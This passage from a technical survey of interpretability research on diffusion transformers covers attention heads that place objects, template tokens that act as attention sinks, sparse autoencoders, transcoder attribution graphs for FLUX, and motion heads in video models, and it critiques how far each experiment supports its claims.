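where $M_i$ measures how far the chosen object covers image token $i$, and $T_j$ is 1 if text token $j$ has the chosen role and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the steps leaves one number per head, so a 12 by 12 table shows which heads link an object to, say, the relation words.

For the first object in the caption, a single head stood out: head 8 in layer 2. It is active from the first denoising step, when the image is pure noise, so its queries can depend only on position. The weights confirm this. If $p_i$ is the position vector of image token $i$ and $r$ is the vector for a relation word, the match

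$$(W_Q\, p_i)^{\top} (W_K\, r)$$

forms a smooth gradient across the canvas. For "above" it is highest at the top. The map for a compound relation is the sum of two simple ones, so "above and to the left of" gives the highest values in the top left corner. The head's VO part then writes a vector to the image tokens there, which marks the place for the first object.

Head 3 in layer 4 supplies the shape. It is most active between steps 4 and 8, when image tokens in the marked area attend to "square" and those at the other object's location attend to "circle". This pattern holds regardless of which relation the caption states or which shape comes first.

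Wang and colleagues tested both heads by ablation. Removing the first head's attention to the relation words reduced relation accuracy from 67% to 33%. They count a diagonal placement as "above", so two correct objects placed at random would score about 30% by a rough calculation, which means the model places objects almost at random without this head. Removing the second head's attention to the shape words reduced shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. That is still high, and no other head had much effect in either test, so the model must have other ways to get the shape right.

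To test whether the second head uses the first head's mark, they built artificial image tokens from position vectors and the first head's output. The second head attended from the marked places to the word "square". When they left out the first head's output, this attention pattern was weak. The mark is enough to direct the second head's attention, although the test measured only attention, not the finished picture.

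The same kind of relation head appeared in three sizes of the model. The smallest model, with three layers, had no such head and placed the objects correctly in only 5% of images.

### Why the T5 model uses another circuit

Many image generators encode captions with T5, a language model whose encoder uses attention to mix information between words. Each word's vector therefore contains information about the rest of the sentence. When Wang and colleagues trained the same image model with T5, they found no clear attention head linking objects to relation words. Hiding the relation words from the image tokens had little effect, but hiding the second shape word ("circle" in our example) cut accuracy on shapes and relations by about 50%.

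They then described the vector of the second shape word as a sum of four parts:

$$V^{*} \approx V_{\text{shape 2}} + V_{\text{colour 2}} + V_{\text{shape 1}} + V_{\text{relation}} .$$

The relation accounted for 12% of the variation in T5's output and 21% after the layer where the image model first processes the text. Head 7 in layer 3 turns $V_{\text{relation}}$ into a gradient across the canvas, much as the relation head does in the simpler model. In a causal test on the prompt "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", subtracting the "lower left" vector from the token for "square" and adding three times the "lower right" vector moved the objects to match the new relation. The objects kept their shapes and colours.

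The T5 model makes many more errors if the caption contains an extra "the". The table shows relation accuracy for the largest model with each text encoder.

| Text encoder | "square is above circle" | "square is above the circle" |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 84.3% | 86.2% |
| T5 | 80.8% | 49.8% |
| CLIP | 75.9% | 78.2% |

The extra word changes T5's vector for the shape that follows, and part of this change points along the relation vectors. The image model responds as if the caption contained a different relation. Averaged over all relations, the first object ended up 34 pixels left of the second and 25 pixels above it on a 128-pixel-wide canvas, when both averages should be near zero.

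Wang and colleagues conclude that a circuit is fragile when it reads the object and the relation from one token. Their CLIP results are evidence against this as a general rule, because a smaller model with the CLIP encoder also depends mainly on the second shape word, but adding "the" did not harm it. Another likely cause of the fragility is that the training captions never put "the" before a shape.

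### How far the toy models speak for large ones

A large model sees millions of natural captions, from which it could learn that the word "the" doesn't affect where objects go. The fragility may therefore be specific to the toy model. The circuits might carry over better, but there is little evidence. Wang and colleagues examined PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained model, and found non-trivial accuracy for only 8 of 30 pairs of objects. They then hid words one at a time in the best prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human". The relation word mattered most, unlike in the toy T5 model, and the nouns also carried some spatial information. They analyzed the weights and identified three candidate heads, but they don't report ablating them.

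*Follow the Flow* (2025) gives some support to the idea that one token can hold a great deal. It found that a single token can represent a whole phrase of the prompt, but 89% of the tokens it tested did not add other items from the prompt to the picture. The test was for objects such as a tree or a lake, so it does not measure how often a noun's token contains a spatial relation.

The toy models mainly show that training can produce such circuits and that the text encoder affects which one develops. They use cross-attention, so they are weaker evidence about MM-DiTs, which also update the text tokens.

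### Template tokens that come to hold meaning

Qwen-Image, an MM-DiT from Alibaba, uses a language model as its text encoder. Its software wraps each prompt in a fixed chat template, and five of the template's tokens enter the diffusion transformer after the prompt: a marker that ends the user's turn, a marker that opens the reply, the word "assistant" and two line breaks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, found that these tokens are attention sinks, meaning they attract far more attention than their content would suggest. For the prompt "An apple", image tokens gave 23% of their attention to the template and 2% to the prompt. With prompts of about 82 tokens, the prompt received more total attention than the template, but each template token still received about seven times as much as each prompt token.

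The template tokens contain almost nothing about the prompt when they enter the diffusion transformer. Replacing them with those from a different prompt left the object in the image unchanged. Replacing them with their average over 100 prompts also usually changed little, with a median similarity of 0.99 between the original and new images. In a few cases, the object changed or was replaced by a portrait of a person, which the model also generates from an empty prompt.

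To look inside the transformer, Li, Li and colleagues ran a single denoising step of a fast version of the model. They stopped the template tokens from attending to the prompt, one block after another, and the apple still appeared. When they instead stopped the template tokens from attending to the image, the apple disappeared within two blocks. They infer that information flows from the prompt to the image in the first block and from the image to the template in the second. Later blocks can then read it from the template.

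In another experiment, the researchers copied the queries, keys and values of more and more heads from a run for "A banana" into a run for "An apple". The apple did not become a banana when they started with the heads that attend most to the prompt, but when they started with the heads that attend least, it did so after about 18% of the 1,440 heads. How much a head attends to the prompt is therefore a poor guide to whether it determines the object.

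These transplants also replaced the image tokens' queries, keys and values, so they do not show that the template holds the object's identity. In a further test, the researchers copied only the template tokens' queries, keys and values. This disrupted the apple early on but never produced a banana, even when they did it in every block. The picture drifted towards the default portrait instead. Li, Li and colleagues conclude that image tokens hold part of the identity. The template tokens seem necessary for keeping the apple but insufficient for replacing it.

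Because image tokens attend heavily to the template, the masking result might show only that abnormal template activations ruin a picture, whatever information they normally hold. Replacing the template's activations in each block with their average over many prompts would test this.

Removing heads during the last 80% of denoising steps gives a more practical comparison. The scores come from GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers and colours.

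| Heads removed (288 of 1,440) | GenEval score |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1 |
| Those that attend most to the prompt | 75.5 |
| Those that attend most to the template | 69.6 |
| Random | 51.3 |

The heads that read the template matter more than those that read the prompt, at least after the early steps. But removing random heads does much more damage than removing either group. One reason is that a random set includes heads that connect image tokens to each other, and losing even a small fraction of those turns the picture into incoherent patches.

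The attention pattern in Qwen-Image also appears in FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo, two other models that use language models as text encoders. Template tokens received 92% of the attention that image tokens gave to text in FLUX.2 and 67% in Krea-2-Turbo. Transplanting heads gave similar results in both.

### Locating concepts from attention outputs

In *ConceptAttention*, Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025) found that comparing tokens' attention outputs locates concepts more accurately than attention maps do. Their method, developed on FLUX.1, starts with a few words such as "dragon" and "sky", which need not appear in the prompt. T5 turns each word into a concept token, which passes through the joint-attention layers using the model's weights for text. Concept tokens attend to the image and to one another, but no image or prompt token attends to them, so adding them doesn't change the image.

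In each layer, let $o_i$ be the attention output at image token $i$ and $o_k$ the attention output at concept token $k$. The score for concept $k$ at that place is

$$\phi_{ik} = \frac{\exp(o_i \cdot o_k)}{\sum_{k'} \exp(o_i \cdot o_{k'})} .$$

Helbling and colleagues averaged these scores over the last 10 of 18 layers. To test the maps, they added noise to real photographs, ran the model on them and compared the results with outlines drawn by people. The table gives the mean overlap between predicted and true regions, where 100 is perfect. DINO's attention maps do not distinguish between classes, so the last column has no figure for DINO.

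| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one class per image | PascalVOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention (FLUX.1) | 71.04 | 76.45 | 51.39 |
| Attention weights (FLUX.1) | 59.90 | 54.77 | 27.04 |
| TextSpan (CLIP) | 54.50 | 56.24 | 38.10 |
| Attention maps (DINO) | 69.44 | 64.33 | – |

The overlap depends heavily on which vectors are compared. On ImageNet-Segmentation, comparing the value vectors of image and concept tokens gave an overlap of only 29.68. Letting the concept tokens attend to one another as well as to the image also helps, raising the overlap from 61.96 to 71.04. Helbling and colleagues suggest that this keeps the concepts distinct.

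These results show that FLUX.1's attention outputs contain accurate information about where things are, but not that the model uses this information to draw them. The concept tokens are absent when the model generates a picture normally, and the study did not change any attention outputs to see whether the picture changed.

### Attention maps as explanations

Attention maps usually label each text token with the word it started as. This label is accurate in the toy model with random vectors, where each token contains only its own word and position. In the T5 model, a map would show image tokens attending to "circle" when they are also getting information about "above and to the left of" from the same token. In Qwen-Image, it would show them attending to an end-of-turn marker. Interpreting a map therefore requires testing what its tokens contain, for example by replacing their vectors with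 those from another prompt.

The amount of attention a token receives is also an unreliable measure of its importance. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, hid the most-attended tokens in Stable Diffusion 3, nearly all of which were text tokens. Hiding up to 50 of them in a middle layer did not measurably change how well pictures matched their prompts, as scored by CLIP. But hiding the single most-attended token changed the pictures' appearance about six times as much as hiding a random one. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, removed three sink tokens from FLUX.1 throughout generation, and the average of four quality scores fell by only 0.6%.

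These findings may be consistent with the ones on Qwen-Image. Wu and Summa hid tokens in at most three layers, so the same information could reach the image through the other layers, and a CLIP score can miss errors in the details. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 also don't use a chat template. Hiding the template from image tokens in every block of Qwen-Image would be a closer comparison.

Altering some attention maps does change how well the image matches the prompt. *Seg4Diff* (2025) found that in the ninth block of Stable Diffusion 3, the attention from image tokens to each word closely outlines the matching object. Blurring the attention maps in such blocks produced pictures that no longer fitted the prompt, while blurring those in other blocks changed little. The evidence for this is mainly example pictures. ConceptAttention's sharper maps still need a similar test, such as replacing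 the attention outputs in the region marked "dragon" with those from a picture of something else.

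## Can a diffusion transformer's computation be traced feature by feature?

SAEs can describe a token's content, which attention maps do not show, as a set of features. Explaining how one feature produces another also requires a model of the MLPs between them, which transcoders provide.

### Feature dictionaries for FLUX.1

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual stream of FLUX.1[schnell], a version of FLUX.1 that needs only a few denoising steps. At first, more than 99% of the features were dead, meaning almost never active. A few dozen directions held most of the variance, so an SAE could explain over 60% of the variance with fewer than 1,000 features. Many of these directions align with single channels, so they may include the massive channels that Gan and colleagues found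 in FLUX. Rescaling all directions to equal variance before training reduced the share of dead features to below 30%.

They also tried inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), which builds its dictionary from real activation vectors. It goes through the data and adds each vector that the current dictionary reconstructs poorly. Every entry can therefore be traced to a specific image patch, and building the dictionary takes minutes.

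A multimodal language model described each feature from the images that activated it most, then judged whether other images fitted the description. On this test, SAE and ITDA features scored about equally well, and both generally scored higher than single MLP neurons. On visual inspection, the ITDA features mostly represented colours, textures and regions, while the SAE features more often represented objects such as hats and faces. The scores do not capture this difference because a feature for red areas can be as easy to recognize as one for hats.

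To steer the model, Shabalin and colleagues added a feature's direction to the tokens in a chosen area of the image. This often produced what the feature seemed to represent, but only if the prompt was already related to it. For example, a feature for anime style changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Steering in all seven steps caused visible artifacts, so they steered only in the first five. They had trained the SAEs on activations from pure noise, which may be one reason steering worked poorly in later steps. Subtracting features removed only small details.

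In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 SAEs on two other diffusion transformers. They tested steering with the 30 SAEs from the middle layers on 1,000 edits, such as making a dress red. For each edit, they chose one feature by comparing the request with the image patches that activate each feature. The best SAEs achieved 78 to 86% of the improvement from steering along a direction computed with a finished example of the edited image. These figures are optimistic because they picked the best steering strength for each image using the same score that measured success. The comparison also included no random directions. They also confirmed that an SAE with a poor dictionary can still reconstruct activations well, since one SAE explained 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its features.

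### One dictionary for every denoising step

An SAE trained on all denoising steps must reconstruct activations whose scale and average change as the noise falls. *TIDE* therefore rescales and shifts the SAE's input by amounts that depend on the step, as AdaLN does inside the transformer. Across the 28 layers of a PixArt model, this lowered the average reconstruction error on new data from 0.0126 to 0.0102 and raised the average cosine similarity between original and reconstructed activations from 0.962 to 0.964. A plain SAE thus fits somewhat worse, but still reasonably well.

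*TIDE*'s evidence that the features are meaningful is mostly visual. The paper averages the features over 1,000 images that share an element, such as a shadow, and highlights the tokens most similar to this average. The highlighted areas match the element, but this tests a combination of many features, not whether any single feature represents a shadow. The paper also changes features to remove Rococo ornament from a house and to make a boy look older, but it doesn't measure either effect.

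Tracing is also difficult because much of an activation is carried over from the previous step. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) compared activations ten steps apart in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which uses a U-Net. A linear formula predicted 67% of the variance in the later activations from the earlier ones. If a cat appears early, a "cat" feature may stay active until the end without showing which step introduced the cat. Yeung and colleagues therefore trained an SAE on the parts that the formula did not predict. It explained 31% of the variance in those parts, compared with 18% for an SAE trained on the full activations, but it was worse at reconstructing the full activations.

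A shared dictionary can still work if it receives the step as an input. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) used one for all 50 steps and four blocks of SDXL, another U-Net. The dictionary left 40% of the variance unexplained, compared with 49% for four separate dictionaries, although those came from a version of the model that runs in a single step.

### Transcoders for an MM-DiT

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained the first transcoders for an MM-DiT, FLUX.1[schnell]. The model has 19 double-stream blocks, with separate weights for text and image tokens, followed by 38 single-stream blocks that use the same weights for both. Mazur and colleagues trained one transcoder for the text MLP and one for the image MLP in each of the first 16 blocks.

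If $x$ is the MLP's input at one token and $t$ the denoising step, the transcoder computes

$$\tilde{x} = (1 + a_t)\odot x + c_t, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\tilde{x} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

A small network computes the scale $a_t$ and the shift $c_t$ from the step, as in *TIDE*. The vector $z$ holds the strengths of 49,152 features, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature writes. Training minimizes

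$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \hat{y}\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z\rVert_1 ,$$

where $y$ is the MLP's real output and the second term keeps most features at zero.

Without information about the denoising step, transcoders for the image stream did about as well as with it. In the text stream, the error roughly doubled in block 6, and in block 12 the transcoder needed 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active features to reach a similar error. Whether a dictionary needs information about the step therefore depends on which activations it describes.

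Mazur and colleagues also trained SAEs with the same design to reconstruct the MLPs' outputs. In three blocks and both streams, the transcoders matched the SAEs or did slightly better with the same number of active features, so making the computation traceable did not reduce accuracy.

The text transcoders leave about 1% of the variance or less unexplained, but the image transcoders leave between 4 and 30%. When all 32 transcoders replaced their MLPs during generation, the final latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the originals. The pictures kept their composition but lost fine detail. The transcoders are also large. Each has about 304 million weights, for a total of 9.7 billion, and they describe only part of a model that has 12 billion.

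### Splitting one feature into its causes

A graph in *DifFRACT* explains one feature, at one token and one denoising step, for one prompt. To make an exact calculation possible, Mazur and colleagues run the model once and then build a substitute with three changes:

- Each layer normalization keeps the divisor it had in that run.
- Each attention head keeps its attention weights from that run, though its VO part still copies whatever the tokens contain.
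- Each MLP becomes its transcoder plus a constant that makes up for the transcoder's error in that run.

On this input the substitute gives the same output as the original, apart from rounding. As long as the same features stay active, everything in it is now linear. The target's preactivation $h$, its value before the ReLU, is therefore a sum of separate contributions. A source feature $s$ contributes

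$$A_{s} = z_s\,\big(g \odot \tilde{\alpha}\big)^{\top} d_s ,$$

where $z_s$ is its activation, $d_s$ the direction it writes and $\tilde{\alpha}$ the AdaLN gate on the MLP's output. The gradient $g$ measures how much $h$ would change if the residual stream changed just after the source's block. One backward pass through the substitute gives $g$ for every earlier block and token. The transcoders' errors and the model's input embeddings contribute in a similar way, and all contributions add up to $h$ minus a constant. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of attribution for a language model that takes in images.

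Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target is a feature for red. A "stop sign" feature with activation 4 adds 0.5 per unit of activation, so it contributes +2. A "white" feature with activation 3 adds −0.4 per unit, so it contributes −1.2. If errors and inputs add 0.4 and the constant is −0.2, then $h$ = 1.0 and the red feature is active. The sum is exact for this run, but deleting "stop sign" in the real model might not lower $h$ by 2, because attention, normalization and the set of active features could all change.

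### Building and pruning the graph

Tracing every source back to its own sources would take too many backward passes. Mazur and colleagues therefore start at the target and repeatedly expand the 50 features that seem to influence it most, up to a limit of 1,000 backward passes. This takes about 40 minutes per graph on an H100 GPU. Features that the search found but did not expand become "truncation errors".

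For a target in the image stream, the result has a median of 10,356 vertices, because the same feature or error counts separately at every token. Adding up each one's contributions over all tokens leaves about 900. The next step ranks them by their total influence on the target through all paths. If $\bar{A}$ holds the sizes of the edges, scaled so that the edges into each vertex add up to 1, the influences are the entries of

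$$B = \bar{A} + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{A}^3 + \dots = (I - \bar{A})^{-1} - I .$$

The first term counts direct edges, the second counts paths of two edges, and so on. Pruning keeps the vertices that supply 80% of the influence in each stream and the edges that supply 98% of what remains, which leaves a median of 310 vertices and about 16,000 edges. A person then reads the important features and groups those that seem to mean the same thing.

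Mazur and colleagues checked the graphs against the original model by removing the 30 most influential features in each of 86 graphs, one at a time, and measuring how the other features changed. The median rank correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.69 for graphs of image features and 0.56 for those of text features, so the graphs predict fairly well which effects are large. The test compares only the sizes of effects, not their signs, so it does not check whether a feature predicted to suppress another does so.

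### Why a white stop sign comes out red

FLUX.1[schnell] usually draws a red stop sign when prompted for a white one. In block 10, the image stream has a feature that responds to red areas on any object. The feature's graph for this prompt shows that features on the words "stop sign", associated with red things, increase its activation. Features for the requested white reduce it, but not enough to prevent a red sign.

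This suggests suppressing the associations as well as the red feature. Mazur and colleagues tested this on the stop sign, a black ladybug and a blue pomegranate, with 30 images each. They got the requested colour in a minority of images when they suppressed only the red feature, and in 26 to 30 of the 30 images per object when they also suppressed three of its associative sources.

Changing four features might work better than changing one, regardless of how the features were chosen. A second experiment kept the red feature and varied how the other three were chosen, using eight prompts with 30 images each. An annotator labelled the images without knowing which method had produced them.

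| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Plus the three that differ most from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Plus the three most often active together with red | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

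The graph's features produced the requested colour only slightly more often than features that are often active together with red, and the difference was not statistically significant. The graph's features also destroyed fewer objects, but when a vision-language model labelled the same images, that gap shrank from 7.9 points to 2.5 and was no longer significant. Attempts to make a strawberry blue account for 30 of the roughly 33 objects they did destroy, presumably because a strawberry is hard to recognize without red.

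The graph did better on two other models, where the vision-language model was the only judge. On FLUX.1[dev], which runs in 50 steps, the graph's features produced the requested colour in 81.9% of the images that were red without intervention, compared with 62.7% for features often active together with red. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the figures were 65.7% and 41.4%, but the graph's features also destroyed a third of the objects.

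Mazur and colleagues "suppressed" the features by multiplying each activation by −80. This does more than turn them off, because a transcoder feature is never negative in normal use. The experiment shows that the chosen directions can control colour, but setting the features to zero would be a better test of how much they normally contribute to the red stop sign.

### Suppressors and positions

Negative edges can reveal features that suppress a competing concept. In the graph of a "cat" feature, Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that responds to the word "dog" and suppresses "cat". On prompts for a dog, strongly suppressing the dog features produced a cat in 1 of 36 images, and inverting the text feature alone never did. Doing both at lower strengths produced a cat in 13 of 36. This supports the negative edge in the graph, though inverting another dog-related feature would show whether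 the effect is specific to this one.

Another case suggests how a large model handles position. When the prompt describes a red house on the left and a blue car on the right, the graph of a "red" feature contains text features for "left". These are active on the whole phrase about the house, much as the noun's token carries the spatial relation in Wang and colleagues' small T5 model. If the prompt swaps the two objects, the graph contains features for "right" instead. Strengthening the "right" features and inverting the "left" features moved the red object to the right half in 85% of images.

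Some requests fail even though the text stream seems to represent them. In FLUX, the word "without" in the prompt "a room without a cat" activates text features for emptiness. Amplifying these features left the cat out of 12.5% of images, compared with 8.75% without intervention. Suppressing the features for "cat" removed the cat from every image.

### From the prompt to the picture

Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image features at each of the four denoising steps to see how the computation changes. Sources in the text stream supplied 89.9% of the total attribution at the first step and 5.4% at the last. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because generation starts from noise and the image tokens contain little information at first.

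Intervening on the text features for "cat" supports the pattern. Suppressing them in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, but suppressing them in the last two steps removed it from none of 36. By then, the image tokens apparently carry enough information about the cat to produce it without those features.

FLUX.1[dev] shows nearly the same shift, with the image stream's share rising from 22.1% to 93.9% between matching noise levels. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it rises from 8.5% to only 63.9%. The text embeddings in that model still directly supply 17% of the attribution at the last measured step, compared with about 1% in the FLUX models.

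### How much of the model a graph covers

The graphs cover only the first 16 of FLUX.1[schnell]'s 57 blocks. Mazur and colleagues judge interventions by the final image, so each effect also passes through 41 blocks that the graphs don't cover. Even within the first 16, features account for only 46% of an image feature's preactivation, after subtracting the constant. Errors account for 30%, the input embeddings for 12%, and thresholds and pruning for the rest. Features account for much more of a text feature's preactivation, at 84%.

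Tracing everything in one image this way is impractical, because graphing just one feature at each of the 1,024 image tokens in each of the four steps would take about 114 days on one H100. Mazur and colleagues looked through roughly 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs and pursued those that suggested a testable hypothesis. Their cases show what tracing can find, but not how often a randomly chosen feature would have an understandable graph.

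### What frozen attention leaves out

Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph can show that the red feature receives content from the words "stop sign", but not why the image tokens attend to those words. This limitation matters a great deal for a prompt such as "a red apple and a blue cup", because matching each colour to the right object depends largely on which words each image token attends to.

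Such a graph could miss part of the computation in Wang and colleagues' small model with random text vectors. In that model, one head marks the place for the first object, and the mark changes a later head's queries so that it attends to the word "square". With attention frozen, the graph would omit this effect, and the shape would seem to come from the word "square" alone.

The interventions do not close this gap, because they run in the real model, where attention can change. Suppressing a feature might alter the picture by redirecting attention rather than by acting through the path in the graph. Repeating an intervention with the attention weights fixed at their original values would separate the two effects.

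## How do video diffusion transformers link one frame to the next?

To show a rolling ball, a video generator has to draw it in every frame at positions that form a plausible path. Inside the transformer, information passes between frames only through attention, so the design of the attention layers determines what researchers can measure.

### Separate and joint attention

Open-Sora, an open-source video generator, uses divided attention, as TimeSformer does, with separate spatial and temporal heads. With 16 frames, a temporal head computes a 16 × 16 table of weights for each position, which shows how much each frame attends to every other. But the head attends only to the same position in other frames, so it can't follow a ball that has rolled into another patch. The model has to combine temporal and spatial attention to do that.

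CogVideoX uses joint attention over all frames and the prompt. Wan uses joint attention only among the video tokens and takes in the prompt through cross-attention. In both models, a single head can match a ball in one frame with its new position in another. However, attention within a frame and attention between frames share one set of weights, as does attention to the text in CogVideoX, so researchers have to separate them before they can measure each one.

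### Matching points between frames

Nam, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers*, built a framework called DiffTrack to test whether attention in CogVideoX-2B matches a point with the same point in later frames. They used 100 videos that the model had generated, half with a moving object and half with a moving camera. A separate tracking program supplied the correct paths. For a point $p$ in the first frame, the position that attention predicts in frame $j$ is

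$$\hat{p}^{\,j} = \arg\max_x \; q^{1}_{p} \cdot k^{j}_{x},$$

the position $x$ whose key best matches the point's query.

An accurate match does not necessarily influence the video, so Nam and colleagues also measured the highest attention weight between the point and the other frame (confidence) and the total attention from the point to other frames. They normalized the three measures and took their harmonic mean, which is low if any of them is low. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.25 but an ordinary average of 0.63. Some layers had high confidence but matched points incorrectly, because they matched each point with the same position in every frame, even when the point had moved. Other layers matched points accurately but gave about half of their attention to the text.

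CogVideoX-2B has 30 layers and ran for 50 denoising steps. Of the 1,500 combinations of layer and step, the 20 best at matching between frames all came from a single layer. Matching improved as the noise fell, then became slightly worse near the end, when attention within frames and to the text rose again. Matching was also concentrated in a few layers in CogVideoX-5B and HunyuanVideo, another joint model. In a version of CogVideoX-2B trained to animate a given image, matching worsened sharply in the late steps.

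Nam and colleagues then made a second prediction at each step, with attention between frames set to zero in layers 13, 17 and 21, and steered the video away from that prediction, much as Detail Guidance does with massive channels. Human raters preferred the motion in the guided videos 85% of the time for CogVideoX-2B and 59% of the time for CogVideoX-5B, so attention between frames in these layers affects motion. But the raters compared guided with unguided videos, and the comparison doesn't show that these layers matter more than others. Setting the attention to zero also removes everything that passes between frames in these layers, not only the correct matches.

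### Motion heads and structure heads

Jung, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads*, compared the attention heads of CogVideoX. They sorted the heads by whether their attention mainly connects frames or stays within a frame. For each head they computed a displacement map, which records how far each patch is from its best match in another frame, and compared it with the motion measured by a separate program. The maps from heads that connect frames agreed better with this motion, so the paper calls these heads motion-specific. They also identified structure heads, which concentrate their attention on few tokens and whose outputs preserve the layout of the scene. They found both kinds in Wan as well.

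The HALO method uses these heads to transfer motion from a reference video to a new one. It repeatedly adjusts the new video's latent until the displacement maps of its motion heads resemble those of the reference. It also copies value vectors from the reference's structure heads. HALO scored 66.2 for how closely the new video followed the reference motion when it used motion heads, compared with 63.1 using all heads and 53.6 using spatial heads.

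Motion transfer therefore works, but this method uses the motion heads mainly to measure motion. It changes the latent, which every head then processes, so the result shows that these heads are good measures of motion but not that they produce it. The advantage over using all heads is also small compared with the effect of other settings. For example, raising the number of optimization steps from 12 to 15 lowered the score from 66.2 to 56.0.

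Copying values from the structure heads, a direct intervention, raised the score from 61.3 to 66.2 when added to the rest of the method, while copying from all heads caused visual artifacts. In a separate test, Jung and colleagues disturbed the motion heads to make a worse prediction, then guided the video away from it. This increased a measure of movement by 15% compared with the unguided model, but there was no comparison with other heads, so the effect may not be specific to motion heads.

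### How temporal heads specialize during training

Neither study shows how such heads arise. In *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026) trained Open-Sora models from scratch and tracked every temporal head during training. The models had 306 million, 760 million or 1.03 billion weights, and each size was trained from three random seeds. All nine runs used 16-frame clips of human actions.

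They scored how strongly each head concentrates its attention on particular frames. If $p_q$ is the list of weights that frame $q$ gives to the 16 frames, the score is

$$c = 1 - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{q=1}^{16} \frac{H(p_q)}{\log 16}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{16} p_i \log p_i ,$$

averaged over positions and videos. A head that gives every frame a weight of 1/16 has an entropy $H$ of log 16 and scores 0. A head in which each frame attends only to itself has an entropy of 0 and scores 1. If each frame gives 0.764 of its attention to itself and spreads the rest evenly, the score is about 0.57. One real head with this share of self-attention scored 0.66, so the rest of its attention was less even. The score does not depend on which frames receive the attention. A head that reads only from the previous frame would also score close to 1.

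Ha and colleagues selected heads whose score rose by more than 0.1 between the first and last checkpoints and whose trend changed during training. The table shows how many they found.

| Model size | Temporal heads | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 306 million | 256 | 17 | 10 | 21 |
| 760 million | 448 | 16 | 23 | 16 (fewer checkpoints) |
| 1.03 billion | 588 | 75 | 26 | 23 |

In the runs with a full set of checkpoints, these heads make up about 4 to 13% of the total. They don't show up in the average over all heads, which stayed flat or fell in every run. In run A of the 760-million model, the overall average fell from 0.252 to 0.110, while the average of the 16 selected heads rose from 0.258 to 0.488.

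The exact share means little, because many heads lie near the threshold of 0.1. In run B of the 760-million-parameter model, the rule selected 23 heads on the full set of checkpoints, which ran to about step 95,000, but 81 on a smaller set that ended at step 38,000.

Only the first block recurred reliably across seeds. Runs A and B of the 760-million-parameter model shared 5 selected heads, all in the first block, compared with about 0.8 expected by chance (16 × 23/448). Without that block, none of the nine comparisons between runs of the same size met the study's threshold for reproduction. The particular heads within the block seem to be interchangeable, because each run selected 8 of the block's 16 heads and chance alone would give an overlap of 4, close to the observed 5.

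In the 760-million-parameter model, Ha and colleagues examined the final attention maps of 34 selected heads. In 20 of them, each frame attended mostly to itself, and in 13 mostly to a neighbouring frame. One head attended mainly to the next frame in run A and to the previous one in run B. A temporal head with concentrated attention therefore may not link frames, because a head that attends only to its own frame brings in no information from the others.

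Ha and colleagues tested whether the selected heads matter by setting the outputs of ten of them to zero in run A and generating 32 videos from the same noise. They had predicted that warp error, a measure of inconsistency between frames, would rise.

| Heads removed | Warp error | Motion (pixels per frame) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0285 | 3.55 |
| Ten selected heads | 0.0257 | 2.65 |
| Ten random heads | 0.0254 | 3.23 |

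Warp error did not rise, but it depends strongly on how much the picture moves. Removing either the selected heads or random ones reduced motion, so warp error could fall even if the frames fitted together less well. The reduction in motion was larger for the selected heads, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.062). The warp error result therefore leaves open whether the selected heads help keep a video coherent.

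### Heads that change the path

Ablations in Wan2.1 distinguish more clearly between following motion and causing it. In *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) mainly studied one prompt, in which a basketball falls and bounces. They looked at the cross-attention from video tokens to the word "basketball". In the first few of 50 denoising steps, it showed several candidate positions for the ball in each frame. These converged to one by about step 5.

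Li and colleagues sorted the cross-attention heads by two measures. One was how much of a head's attention fell on the ball's final path during the first ten steps. The other was an estimate of how much the head contributed to the model's output at the ball's location. They then set groups of heads to zero:

| Shows the path? | Estimated contribution | Effect of removal on the ball |
|---|---|---|
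| Yes | High | Path collapses |
| Yes | Low | Starting position shifts slightly, path otherwise unchanged |
| No | High | Path unchanged |
| No | Low | Path unchanged, if heads in the first two layers are kept |

A head can thus show the path without affecting it. The reverse may also be true, since the ball stopped moving when the last group included the heads in the first two layers. The evidence is mostly example videos. Removing equally large random groups of heads would show how much of the collapse is specific to the heads in the first row.

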